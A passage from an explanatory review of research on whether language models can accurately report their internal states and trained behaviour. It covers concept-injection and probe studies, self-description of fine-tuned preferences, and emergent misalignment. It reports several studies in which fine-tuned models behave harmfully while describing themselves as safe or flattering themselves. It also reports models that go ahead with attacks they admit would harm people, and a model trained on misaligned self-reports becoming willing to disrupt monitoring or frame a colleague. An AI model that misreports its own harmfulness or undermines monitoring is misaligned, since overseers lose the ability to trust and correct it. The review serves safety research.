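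Training again produced correct reports only within a narrow range. Adapters trained on examples with identical text named the injected states on new tasks with 100% accuracy in the smaller models, and nearly always in Qwen2.5-32B. But when Ferrara trained adapters for the smaller models on six directions and tested them on five others, they rarely or never named the new ones correctly when asked with the wording used in training. Qwen2.5-7B called sadness "pain" every time. Like the quantization adapter, these adapters had learned labels for particular internal patterns rather than how to describe the model's internal state in general.

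### How much the prompt matters

A different prompt can reveal information that a model otherwise leaves out. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concept vectors into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a conversation. They then removed the vectors and asked whether the model had detected an injected thought. The text of the first part was fixed, so any information about the injection had to come from the stored activations for that text, rather than from clues in the model's own altered writing.

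The team started the model's reply with "The answer is" and read the probability that the next word would be "yes", rather than sampling answers. With a short explanation of the experiment, that probability averaged 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. They then added a document that explained how information from earlier text can reach later computations and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

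Accurate information seems to explain only part of this. The team also tested prompts that described the alteration incorrectly or vaguely, and filler text as long as the document. They scored each combination by balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on injected trials and accuracy on control trials, so chance is 50%.

The correct description with the informative document scored 70%. A prompt that falsely stated that the researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights scored 84% with the same document. A vague question about whether a concept seemed "particularly salient" also scored 84% with the filler text. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A model's answers may therefore be a useful signal that something has happened, even when they agree with a false account of what it was.

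Injection changed the answers to obvious control questions, such as whether water contains hydrogen, by less than 0.2 percentage points, but it moved answers to control questions that often confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. Under some prompts, these answers moved more than the answers about injection did. Part of the effect may therefore depend on how uncertain the model already is. The vague question has another weakness, because an injected concept may be salient to the model even if the model doesn't detect the injection.

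To see where the answer changed, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to activations from an earlier layer. This shows roughly which word the model would produce if it stopped there. With an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last few layers. Unlike a linear probe, the logit lens needs no labelled examples because it uses the model's own mapping from activations to words. That makes it better evidence that the network was moving towards a correct report, but it doesn't explain why the final answer changed. They suggest that later training may discourage such claims, which would also fit the default "No" circuit that Macar and colleagues found in Gemma.

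The team also asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected. They calculated the mutual information between the concepts and the answers, which measures in bits how much the answers reduce uncertainty about the concept. Identifying every concept correctly would give log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, if all nine were equally likely, and guessing would give zero. The document raised the figure from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, and the best prompt raised it to 1.66. Under that prompt, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time but never identified "cats" or "bread". As in Lederman and Mahowald's test, these results may show only that traces of the concepts persisted after the injection stopped.

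These results do not necessarily conflict with Ferrara's. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts across 22 layers, while Ferrara used one, and they also measured probabilities that are not visible in an ordinary answer. When Ferrara examined probabilities in the pain study, the smaller Qwen model also showed faint traces of directions such as joy, calm and the ocean, but never of pain or sadness. The yes-or-no results in both studies depended strongly on the model and the question, so a flat denial under one prompt is weak evidence that no prompt would elicit a report.

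### Numerical ratings of internal states

A rating can show changes that a yes-or-no answer hides. Martorell (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, asked small models to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were at each turn of everyday conversations. Their chosen numbers hardly varied, so Martorell calculated an average from the probability P(i) that the model assigned to each number:

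expected rating = Σ i × P(i)

Suppose a model assigns 10% to a rating of 6, 60% to 7 and 30% to 8. Its expected rating is 7.2. If those probabilities change to 5%, 50% and 45%, the expected rating rises to 7.4, although the model would answer 7 both times.

In a Llama model with 3 billion weights, the expected ratings had correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 with probe readings taken before the question. Steering the model along the probe's direction also moved its ratings as predicted. Martorell concluded that ratings could usefully supplement probes for tracking a model's state during a conversation.

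The current version of the paper, which Martorell wrote with Bruno Bianchi and retitled *Don't Ask*, reaches a much more negative conclusion. It compares the ratings with probe readings taken before and after the question. Asking the question changed the readings, and the ratings mostly tracked the state after that change. Steering still affected the ratings, so they depended on something inside the model, but not reliably on the state the researchers wanted to measure.

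In six of seven Llama and Gemma models, the model's ratings of an internal state were on average more closely associated with the probe for one of the other states than with the probe for that state. A model's ratings of itself also tended to rise and fall with its ratings of the user. Larger models, up to 27 billion weights, distinguished better between themselves and the user, but their ratings were no more specific to the right state. Martorell and Bianchi advise against using a self-report as a measurement unless it tracks the state the model was in before the question.

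The remaining link between the ratings and the later probe readings could also be partly circular, because the probe reads the same computation that produces the rating and may partly detect the number the model is about to give. All the models in the revised study ran at 4 bits. Without a comparison at full precision, it is unclear whether quantization affected the ratings, the probes or both.

### What a probe's success does not prove

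Martorell and Bianchi's findings count against the ratings only if the probes measure the states the model is rating. They trained their probes on responses that contrasted two states, such as happy and sad. As they acknowledge, these probes may track the emotion expressed in a conversation rather than a separate state of the model. If a rating and a probe disagree, either or both could be wrong. The problem is smaller for quantization or steering, because the experimenter knows what changed and can check the probe against that change.

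Even an accurate probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Ferrara followed the pain direction to the last layer of two models, where a probe could identify the injected state with 99.5% accuracy in Llama and 84% in Qwen2.5-7B. Ferrara then added the direction only at the token where the report begins. Pain became the model's top answer in at most 5 of 60 trials in Llama and 1 of 60 in Qwen, while guessing among the 11 options would give about 5. The pattern from which the probe identified pain therefore did not make either model report pain more often than chance, at least when Ferrara added it at a single token.

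The button experiment shows that the steering affected behaviour, but not that the activity the probe read at the start of the report contributed to it. The vector could have influenced the choice through one route and left an unused trace elsewhere. Correct reports after training show that the model can learn to put the trace into words, but the adapter may have created the connection between the trace and the report rather than uncovered an existing one.

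Changing the activity that a probe reads would be a better test. If removing that activity changes the model's reports or choices, and removing a random direction changes them less, the model was probably using it. Researchers can also copy the difference between altered and unaltered activations into an unaltered run and check whether the model then reports a change. Ferrara proposes this test for the pain direction. Macar and colleagues did something similar when they copied gate activity from injected runs into uninjected ones, which produced false reports.

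A probe's failure is not conclusive either, because a linear probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form, or at a layer or token that the researcher did not examine. A probe can also recognise one alteration perfectly and miss the next. Izawa and colleagues tested their adapter, but not their probe, on unfamiliar quantization methods. If both rely on the fixed rounding errors of particular copies, the probe should fail in the same way.

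## Whether models can describe preferences acquired in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can give a model a preference that is not described anywhere in the fine-tuning data. For example, a dataset might contain only choices between two gambles, with the riskier one always marked as correct, and no description of anyone as a risk-taker. If the trained model then describes itself as risk-seeking, it did not copy that description from the dataset. Researchers call the ability to describe such a preference behavioural self-awareness, and they test it by comparing the model's description with its trained behaviour.

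### Risky choices, insecure code and a word game

Betley and colleagues introduced this test in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). Lindsey recounts that they trained models to prefer risky options, and that the models described their own predisposition as "Risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives another example from the same work, in which a model trained on insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure." According to *Introspection Adapters* (2026), this ability is unreliable in models not trained to describe themselves.

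Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these tests on open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. The third was a word game in which the model learned to get the user to say a secret word without using it. The table shows how often the models correctly described the trained behaviour.

| Behaviour | Model | Fine-tuned in all layers | Fine-tuned in one layer | Steered with one vector |
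|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Secret word "ring" | Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Secret word "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | 68% | 56% | 61% |

The word game was the hardest to describe, perhaps because many of its questions required a particular word. A question like "Do you write secure or insecure code?" has only two answers, so a model could be right half the time by guessing. The paper gives no scores for the models before fine-tuning. The nearest thing to a baseline is that models steered with a vector for the wrong behaviour gave the relevant self-description in about 10% of answers on risk and 20% on code. Training on flawed code can also cause emergent misalignment, which questions about code would not reveal.

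The last column shows that adding one vector to a model's activations can reproduce the self-description. Lindsey takes an earlier result of this kind, on risky choices, as a sign that models' ability to describe their preferences relies partly on a mechanism like the one that detects injected concepts. A simpler explanation is concept leakage, in which a vector that promotes risk also promotes the word "risk". The paper's example questions are all about the model itself, so they don't show whether the altered model would also call a stranger risk-seeking.

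### Random preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models preferences too detailed for one word to describe and too arbitrary to guess. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos. The two options always differed on five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight from −100 to 100 for each attribute. The character chose the option with the higher score:

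score = Σ weight × (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Here is an invented example with only three attributes:

| Attribute | Weight | Range | Condo A | Condo B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area (square feet) | +60 | 500–1,500 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Ceiling height (feet) | −100 | 8–12 | 11 | 9 |
| Walkability | +30 | 0–100 | 40 | 60 |
| **Score** | | | **−21** | **11** |

This Macbeth chooses B, mainly because he dislikes high ceilings. A training example would include the two descriptions and the choice, but not the weights.

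The team fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices for each character, then had them make new choices. A logistic regression estimated the weights that best explained the new choices. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at r = 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned the preferences well.

In separate conversations, the researchers presented similar choices but asked the models only how heavily they weighted each attribute. The reported weights correlated with those behind the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The models' reports from before fine-tuning barely correlated with the new weights (0.10 and −0.01), which rules out common sense as the explanation. A correlation of 0.54 is still modest, because the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights.

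The team then fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to about 0.80, the highest that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people.

Singh and colleagues consider this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but note that it doesn't show a model observing its own decisions. Fine-tuning may have stored a fact such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", which the model later retrieves. The preferences also belong to characters, so the model may have learned about Macbeth rather than about itself. A stored description could become outdated if later training changed the model's choices but not the description.

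### Choices change before descriptions do

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open models and tracked them during training. After 1,000 training steps, the weights behind Qwen3-32B's choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. By step 3,000, the figures had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The team chose the training settings partly for accurate reports, so 0.83 is probably inflated.

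Before this training, every Qwen3 model except the smallest described its existing preferences better than chance. Fine-tuning first made the descriptions worse, and in the comparison of model sizes, only the 32-billion-parameter model began to recover. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, reports ended up negatively correlated with choices, which the researchers cannot fully explain. In some training runs, Gemma 4 31B's reports became accurate at the same time as its choices, but in others they stayed poor even though it chose well.

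The accuracy of the reports seems to depend on where the network stores the preference. Qwen3-14B could not describe its new preferences when the team trained all 40 layers, but it did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Training only later layers gave correlations of about zero or below. The researchers suggest that the network can describe a preference only if it stores it early enough for later layers to put it into words.

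They also estimated how much each part of the added weights contributed to choices and to reports. The two patterns had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in models with inaccurate ones. This measure could help check reports whose accuracy is unknown, but the two groups overlap too much to classify a single model reliably.

The models in these tests answered immediately. When the 32-billion-weight model reasoned first, its reports did not show the same sharp early drop in accuracy, although this result comes from a single training run.

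### Predicting behaviour after it changes

When Binder and colleagues changed the behaviour of a GPT-4o model trained to predict its own responses, its predictions matched the new behaviour more often than the old. About 43% of the predictions matched neither. The result was similar for GPT-4 and weaker for GPT-3.5.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model makes such predictions by simulating itself. When asked whether its answer would be an even number, the model would work out the answer internally and check whether it is even. Any change to the model's weights would also change the simulated answer, so the prediction could change too, even if the model had no updated description of itself. Simulation would also explain why the models failed to predict features of long responses, since they cannot work out a long response in one step.

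The main evidence for privileged access came from comparing models that had learned the same facts. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on the same examples of Llama's behaviour, reached 31.8%. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it (49.4% against 36.6%). Llama had no such advantage in predicting whether it would change its answer under pressure from a user (74.5% against GPT-4o's 76.5%).

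Later tests of privileged access disagree:

- Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared 21 open models' answers to questions about grammar and word choice with the probabilities they assigned to the text. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than expected from its similarity to other models. None of the models had any training in self-prediction, so this does not directly contradict Binder and colleagues.
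- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) did train models to predict their own behaviour. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each did no better at this than the other model did after training on the same data.
- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own behaviour help to predict that behaviour better than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones.

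Training a model to describe its behaviour can change that behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) trained four models to predict their own tendency to agree, measured as how much more often a model affirmed a behaviour when that meant answering "yes" rather than "no". The training also shifted this tendency. Afterwards, Llama 3.3 70B's predictions correlated at 0.93 with its new behaviour and 0.74 with the old behaviour it had learned to report. Qwen2.5 72B's predictions correlated at 0.85 with its new behaviour and 0.95 with its old behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar warn that a trained model may partly describe how it behaved before training. They give Llama as the example, but these figures suggest Qwen is a better one.

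In the same study, repeating Binder-style training raised Llama's accuracy in predicting individual responses from 45.8% to 73.6%, but hardly improved its descriptions of its general tendencies (their correlation with its behaviour rose from 0.18 to 0.19). Three other models showed the same pattern.

### Descriptions that fit any assistant

Blandfort and Pawar's main study covers 12 models that they had not altered. It uses nine tests of behaviour, one of which measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. Each test covers several situations, and the models predicted how often they would show the behaviour in each one. In some versions, the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of the model itself.

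| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, given a description | 0.04 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, given a description | 0.16 |
| Model asked about itself, shown the test questions | 0.24 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, shown the test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' average answer about themselves, shown the test questions | 0.35 |
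| Other models' average behaviour | 0.53 |

Two halves of a set of repeated predictions agreed with a reliability of 0.8 to 0.95, so random variation does not explain the poor results. The models' descriptions were consistent but not specific to the model that gave them.

The fifth row has an advantage over the third because averaging several models' answers removes some of their individual errors. It is fairer to compare each model's answers with its own behaviour and then with the other models' behaviour. These correlations were 0.27 and 0.25 respectively, so the answers described other models almost as well as the model that gave them. Asking models about themselves mainly made their answers more flattering. When they had only a description, they predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

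The self-reports may have failed partly because the models differed little in some of the behaviour tested. On factual ability, only about 4% of the reliably measured variation was specific to a model, since the same subjects were hard for all of them. But on one test of following company policy, about 97% of that variation was specific to a model, and the models' descriptions of themselves still predicted almost nothing about their behaviour.

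How well a model's self-reports match its behaviour also depends on the type of question. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models questionnaires and then tested their risk-taking, honesty and tendency to give in to social pressure in the same conversation. Answers about specific behaviours had an average correlation of 0.40 with what the models did, while scores for broad personality traits had almost no correlation with it.

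This link may partly reflect a model staying consistent with what it has just written. When the questionnaire and the behaviour test took place in separate conversations, the link disappeared for giving in to pressure but remained for honesty and implicit bias. In the shared conversation, however, the link for bias was negative, at −0.59. The more firmly a model stated that it intended to avoid stereotypes, the more stereotyped its answers were. Kocielnik and colleagues expected this from research on people, but an operator who relied on the model's statement would wrongly expect less stereotyped answers.

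### Instilled and existing traits

Models described traits instilled by fine-tuning much better in Bozoukov and colleagues' tests than they described traits they already had in Blandfort and Pawar's. However, naming one trait shared by all the training examples is easier than predicting how often a behaviour occurs in different situations.

Plunkett and colleagues provide a closer comparison, because they also asked their models about 100 new characters for whom they had instilled no preferences. Before the training in accurate reporting, the correlations between reported weights and choices were somewhat lower than for instilled preferences:

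| Model | Instilled preferences | Existing preferences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The gap in self-knowledge may be larger than this. A model can use common sense about what people want from a breakfast cereal both to choose one and to report how much weight it gave each attribute, so its report can match its choices even if it doesn't know how it chose. Researchers could check this by testing whether GPT-4o's reports predict GPT-4o-mini's choices just as well. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) also found that models without an instilled preference only partly identified the attribute that best explained their choices.

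The smaller Qwen3 models described their existing preferences better than chance but were often wrong about the instilled ones, so instilled preferences are not always easier to describe. An instilled trait may be easier to describe when it is strong and unusual, because a generic description of an AI assistant would then be clearly wrong. A fairer test would be to instil a weak tendency that varies between situations, then check whether the model describes it better than other models do.

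## Whether models made harmful by narrow fine-tuning say so

Emergent misalignment is a hard test of self-description because the trait goes far beyond the fine-tuning data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned models to write insecure code and the models began giving harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming. The apparent intent behind the examples seems to matter more than the code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the broad misalignment largely disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course.

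Narrow fine-tuning can make a model much less aligned. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had a judge model rate the alignment of answers to eight open-ended questions on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1 scored 93 before fine-tuning, 94 after fine-tuning on secure code and 42 after fine-tuning on insecure code.

A leading explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and harmful examples push the assistant towards the malicious ones. Some reasoning models rewarded for bad advice named such a character in their written reasoning, for instance a "bad boy" persona, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that harmful fine-tuning strengthens internal features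 linked to deception and jailbreak personas and weakens features linked to the assistant's identity. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removing a small set of persona directions from the activations during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Only some models that have taken on a malicious character describe themselves as malicious, although this explanation might suggest that they all would.

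### Into misalignment and back

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on harmful data. They trained one version of each model on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and another on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then tried to undo the damage by training the altered models on correct trivia answers or secure code.

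They measured harm with 320 provocative prompts, such as requests for insults or dangerous advice. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and a judge model's score for the most harmful of the ten answers counted. The models also assessed themselves, without seeing examples of their own behaviour. They chose between words such as "harmless" and "harmful", placed themselves on a scale from 0 to 10, and rated how well a statement described them. In a fourth format, the prompt set a rule such as "Harmless agents always answer in French" and "Harmful agents always answer in German", and the researchers noted which language the model used. The self-assessed score is the average over the four formats. In this table, 0 is harmless and 1 is harmful:

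| Training data and model | Measured harm: original → misaligned → repaired | Self-assessed harm: original → misaligned → repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, full | 0.07 → 0.80 → 0.18 | 0.00 → 0.64 → 0.00 |
| Trivia, mini | 0.08 → 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.00 → 0.59 → 0.26 |
| Trivia, nano | 0.07 → 0.73 → 0.60 | 0.06 → 0.63 → 0.17 |
| Code, full | 0.07 → 0.41 → 0.17 | 0.00 → 0.59 → 0.08 |
| Code, mini | 0.08 → 0.56 → 0.32 | 0.00 → 0.24 → 0.31 |
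| Code, nano | 0.07 → 0.21 → 0.23 | 0.06 → 0.27 → 0.31 |

Harmful fine-tuning raised both measured and self-assessed harm in all six cases. Across the 15 models (three originals, six misaligned and six repaired), the two scores had a rank correlation of ρ = 0.79. The three originals raise this correlation because they score near zero on both measures. Without them, the published averages give a correlation of about 0.66.

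After the repair, the smaller trivia models' self-assessed harm fell more than their measured harm. The nano model's measured harm fell only from 0.73 to 0.60, while its self-assessed harm fell from 0.63 to 0.17. Its stated intentions improved even more. In hypothetical scenarios about harm, it chose the harmful option 82% of the time before the repair and 3% afterwards. The mini model showed a similar but smaller gap. The code models did not show this pattern. Both scores fell clearly in the full code model and barely changed in the nano one. Only the mini code model's scores moved in opposite directions, with measured harm falling and self-assessed harm rising slightly.

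Counting only the worst of ten answers probably exaggerates the gap. If a model gave harmful answers 60% of the time before a repair and 20% after it, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten would fall only from almost 100% to 89%. The repair may have made harmful answers much rarer than the table suggests. But the original models scored below 0.1 on the same test, so a nano model at 0.60 was far from repaired.

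### Harmful models that identify as safe

The trivia models described themselves wrongly only after the repair. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found models that did so straight after harmful fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5 32B on six harmful datasets, one at a time, and repeated some of the tests on Llama 3.1 70B.

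Each model read 150 pairs of descriptions of AI systems and chose the system in each pair that it more closely resembled. One system was safe, such as a cautious assistant that challenges stereotypes, and the other was harmful, such as an assistant that considers gender equality unnecessary.

| Training data | Qwen: questions with a harmful answer in ten tries | Qwen: chose the misaligned description | Llama: chose the misaligned description |
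|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 95% |
| Extreme sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 76% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% | 1% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% | 10% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% | 14% |

Weckauff and colleagues say the models in the first three rows have "coherent" personas, because their self-descriptions fit their behaviour. They call the personas of the models in the last three rows "inverted". The security model was among the most harmful, yet it identified with the safe assistant every time.

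The harm figures again count a question if any of ten answers was harmful. If every question carried the same risk, a figure of 65% would mean that about 10% of individual answers were harmful, and 97% would mean about 30%. Questions vary in risk, so the true rates are probably higher. Still, a model trained on insecure code that calls itself a mostly safe assistant may not be badly wrong about its typical answer. This can't explain the difference between the two groups, though, because the security and legal models were about as harmful as those in the first group.

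In another test, each model received its own earlier answer to a question and an alternative, and had to pick the one it was more likely to write. Qwen trained on financial, sports or medical advice picked its own answer 99%, 93% and 88% of the time, respectively, when that answer was harmful, but no more often than chance when it was harmless. The insecure-code model instead picked 97% of its harmless answers and 14% of its harmful ones. The security and legal models showed the same pattern, and Llama's results were similar but less extreme.

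The researchers call this output recognition, but each choice was between a harmful answer and a harmless one, only one of which the model had written. A model could produce these results by always picking the harmful answer, or always the harmless one, without recognising its own. The test is better seen as a second way of asking what kind of assistant the model takes itself to be.

In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a purer recognition test, in which models had to tell their own summaries of news articles from another model's. Nearly all the harmfully fine-tuned models scored close to chance.

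Frontier models without this kind of fine-tuning can also act inconsistently with their statements. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that, when asked, several such models consistently stated that a particular attack would harm real people, yet most went ahead with it when they resumed the task.

### How the two studies fit together

The studies used different models and mostly different datasets, and only Weckauff and colleagues asked models to choose between two descriptions. They overlap on insecure code and the four-format self-assessment, where their results nearly agree. On the scale from aligned to misaligned, Vaugrante and colleagues' three code models averaged 0.40. Qwen trained on code, security or legal data scored 0.28 to 0.41, while the original Qwen scored 0.04.

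The conclusions differ because the studies make different comparisons. Vaugrante and colleagues compare each model with its original and find a clear rise. Weckauff and colleagues make each model choose between two descriptions, and a model that scores 0.3 or 0.4 is still nearer the aligned end. They also take the majority choice over ten runs, which hides occasional answers in the other direction. The trivia models, which average 0.73, would probably have chosen the misaligned description if they had been tested this way.

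A rise to 0.3 less clearly reflects self-knowledge. In Vaugrante and colleagues' scoring, an ambiguous reply counts as 0.5 in two of the four formats. A model that replied with nonsense in those two and called itself perfectly aligned in the others would score (0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.25. This may have happened, because their code models often produced random or irrelevant output, such as programming instructions.

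Neither study includes a model that received only harmless fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the rise comes from fine-tuning in general. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) notes that even training on secure code weakens alignment somewhat, so it measures emergent misalignment as the difference between models trained on insecure and secure code.

Costa and Vicente show why such a control matters for questionnaires. They had models answer questions about morality while playing 100 characters. GPT-4o gave the highest or lowest rating 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Across four models, a measure of how consistently a model repeated its answers fell by an average of 75% after insecure code, but also by 60% after secure code. The models gave these ratings in character, but their ratings of themselves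 could become more extreme or erratic for the same reasons.

The question format doesn't seem to fully explain the split between datasets. Tagade and colleagues asked harmfully fine-tuned models "Who are you?" 100 times each. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code mostly gave consistent and correct answers. Most of the other models, including Qwen2.5 32B trained on risky financial and bad medical advice, gave many different answers and often failed to name their real developer. Training on insecure code may therefore leave the assistant's usual self-description largely intact. But that description depends on context, because telling the GPT-4.1 model to reply in a Python string was enough to disturb it.

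These results also cast doubt on the word "coherent". Tagade and colleagues argue that harmful fine-tuning mostly breaks down the assistant's old character instead of installing a stable new one. A model can choose the misaligned description nearly every time and still have no stable account of itself.

### A persona speaking or a reading of internal state

Even a correct admission need not come from a model examining itself. Weckauff and colleagues point out that a model trained on harmful advice may answer as a malicious assistant would. The admission would then be part of the same role as the harmful advice. Vaugrante and colleagues also accept that their models may have learned to describe themselves as misaligned without introspection.

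A model's answers alone can hardly test this explanation, because a malicious persona might admit what it is or lie about it. If one persona produces both the harmful behavior and the admission, the two will also tend to increase and decrease together, as they would if the model were examining itself. Cases in which the behavior changes without the admission, or the admission without the behavior, are more informative.

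In one such case, the repaired trivia models' self-descriptions largely returned to normal while much of the harm remained, as if the training had restored the assistant's usual way of talking about itself faster than its usual behavior. In another, Weckauff and colleagues trained Qwen on 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious, and then on harmful advice. Adding the consciousness examples made the model rate itself as more misaligned than harmful training alone did, but barely changed its measured harm.

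The models were also poor at judging how harmful their individual answers were. Weckauff and colleagues asked them to predict, before answering a question, how harmful a judge would find the answer. All six overestimated the harm of their harmless answers and underestimated the harm of their harmful ones, though guessing towards the middle of the scale could produce this pattern. Seeing the answer first improved their estimates only a little. Models that admitted to being misaligned estimated harm no more accurately than those that denied it.

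Evidence from activations is weaker. Weckauff and colleagues found one direction in activations that separates harmful from harmless answers and another that separates self-assessments as misaligned from self-assessments as aligned. The two directions were nearly at right angles in every model. The researchers suggest that the network represents harmful behaviour and self-assessment separately, so that one could change without the other. However, the angle was much the same in models whose self-descriptions matched their behaviour, so it does not explain why other models' self-descriptions didn't match. As with Miao and Ungar's confidence and accuracy directions, a near-right angle is also weak evidence of separation on its own.

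Probes trained to detect harmful answers did not reliably detect misalignment in self-assessments, and probes trained on self-assessments did not reliably detect it in answers. This result is more telling, though even it may partly reflect the difference between writing a full answer and choosing a word or number.

If models admit to being harmful only when their character has changed markedly, they should be poor at reporting safety shifts that ordinary fine-tuning causes as a side effect. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B that others had published. They measured how each had changed in areas such as fraud and cyberattacks, then asked the models whether they had become safer, riskier or neither. Without special training, the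 models were right 13–32% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This fits the persona explanation, but the question is also harder, because answering it requires comparing the model with an earlier version.

A simple control would be to tell an unaltered model to play a malicious assistant and give it the same questionnaire. If its scores matched the fine-tuned model's, the questionnaire could not show that the fine-tuned model had examined itself.

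A model's self-report would be better evidence if it described something that does not follow from the character, such as giving dangerous medical advice but sound legal advice, and if it were more accurate than an outsider's account. In one test on unaltered models, Blandfort and Pawar gave the model and a separate analyst model the same record of the model's past behaviour. The analyst predicted the model's behaviour in other situations better than the model did (average correlation of 0.28 against 0.19).

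Atkinson and colleagues compared the weights behind models' choices and reports, using a test that could be adapted to harmful models. They ranked the weight matrices added by fine-tuning by their importance for one task, switched on only the highest-ranked ones and ran the other task. Models with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share of the fine-tuning's effect. If the test showed that a misaligned model's admission depended on the weights that produce the harm, the admission would probably not be a memorised phrase.

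A model could also pass, though, if one persona produced both the harm and the admission. That admission would be a useful warning, but it would not show that the model represents the fact that it is harmful, which Lindsey requires for introspection.

Steering could test the persona's role directly. Vetter and colleagues restored misaligned models to nearly their original behaviour by steering single features. Repeating this while also measuring self-assessment would show whether harmful behaviour and the models' reports of it decrease together. If steering changed a model's description of itself but not its harmful behaviour, the admission would mostly reflect the persona.

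### When self-reports become training data

Training on a misaligned model's self-reports can cause misalignment. Tagade and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to express unpopular aesthetic preferences. Despite the mild subject, this led to emergent misalignment, and the model's average misalignment score across four tests rose from 0.03 to 0.49. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the misaligned model's answers to questions from a dataset about AI consciousness.

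The fresh copy became slightly more misaligned on average than the model that wrote the reports. The increase came from two scenarios that tested its willingness to disrupt monitoring or frame a colleague. On questions that test only what a model says, the copy was still less misaligned than that model, so an operator who only talked to it could underestimate the problem. Training on self-reports from the original GPT-4.1 had no similar effect.

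The result covers one model and one dataset, and it does not show that self-reports are especially dangerous. Models can pass on traits through text that seems unrelated to those traits (subliminal learning), so other text from the misaligned model might have had the same effect. Training a third copy on recipes or news summaries written by the misaligned model would show whether the subject of the text matters.

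Training on self-reports can also reduce misalignment. When Tagade and colleagues mixed self-reports into the data on aesthetic preferences, GPT-4.1 became less misaligned than when they mixed in ordinary harmless instructions. At the highest proportion, they added one example for every two already in the data. The source of a self-report therefore matters when training on it, and a misaligned model that describes itself as safe could easily be mistaken for a good source.

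## Training models to report on themselves

Some models habitually deny things about themselves that they could report, and rewarding honest admissions can change this. If the information doesn't affect the model's answers at all, training also has to make it do so. Researchers have tried both kinds of training, with good results on some new cases and frequent false reports on others.

### Admitting what the model already knows

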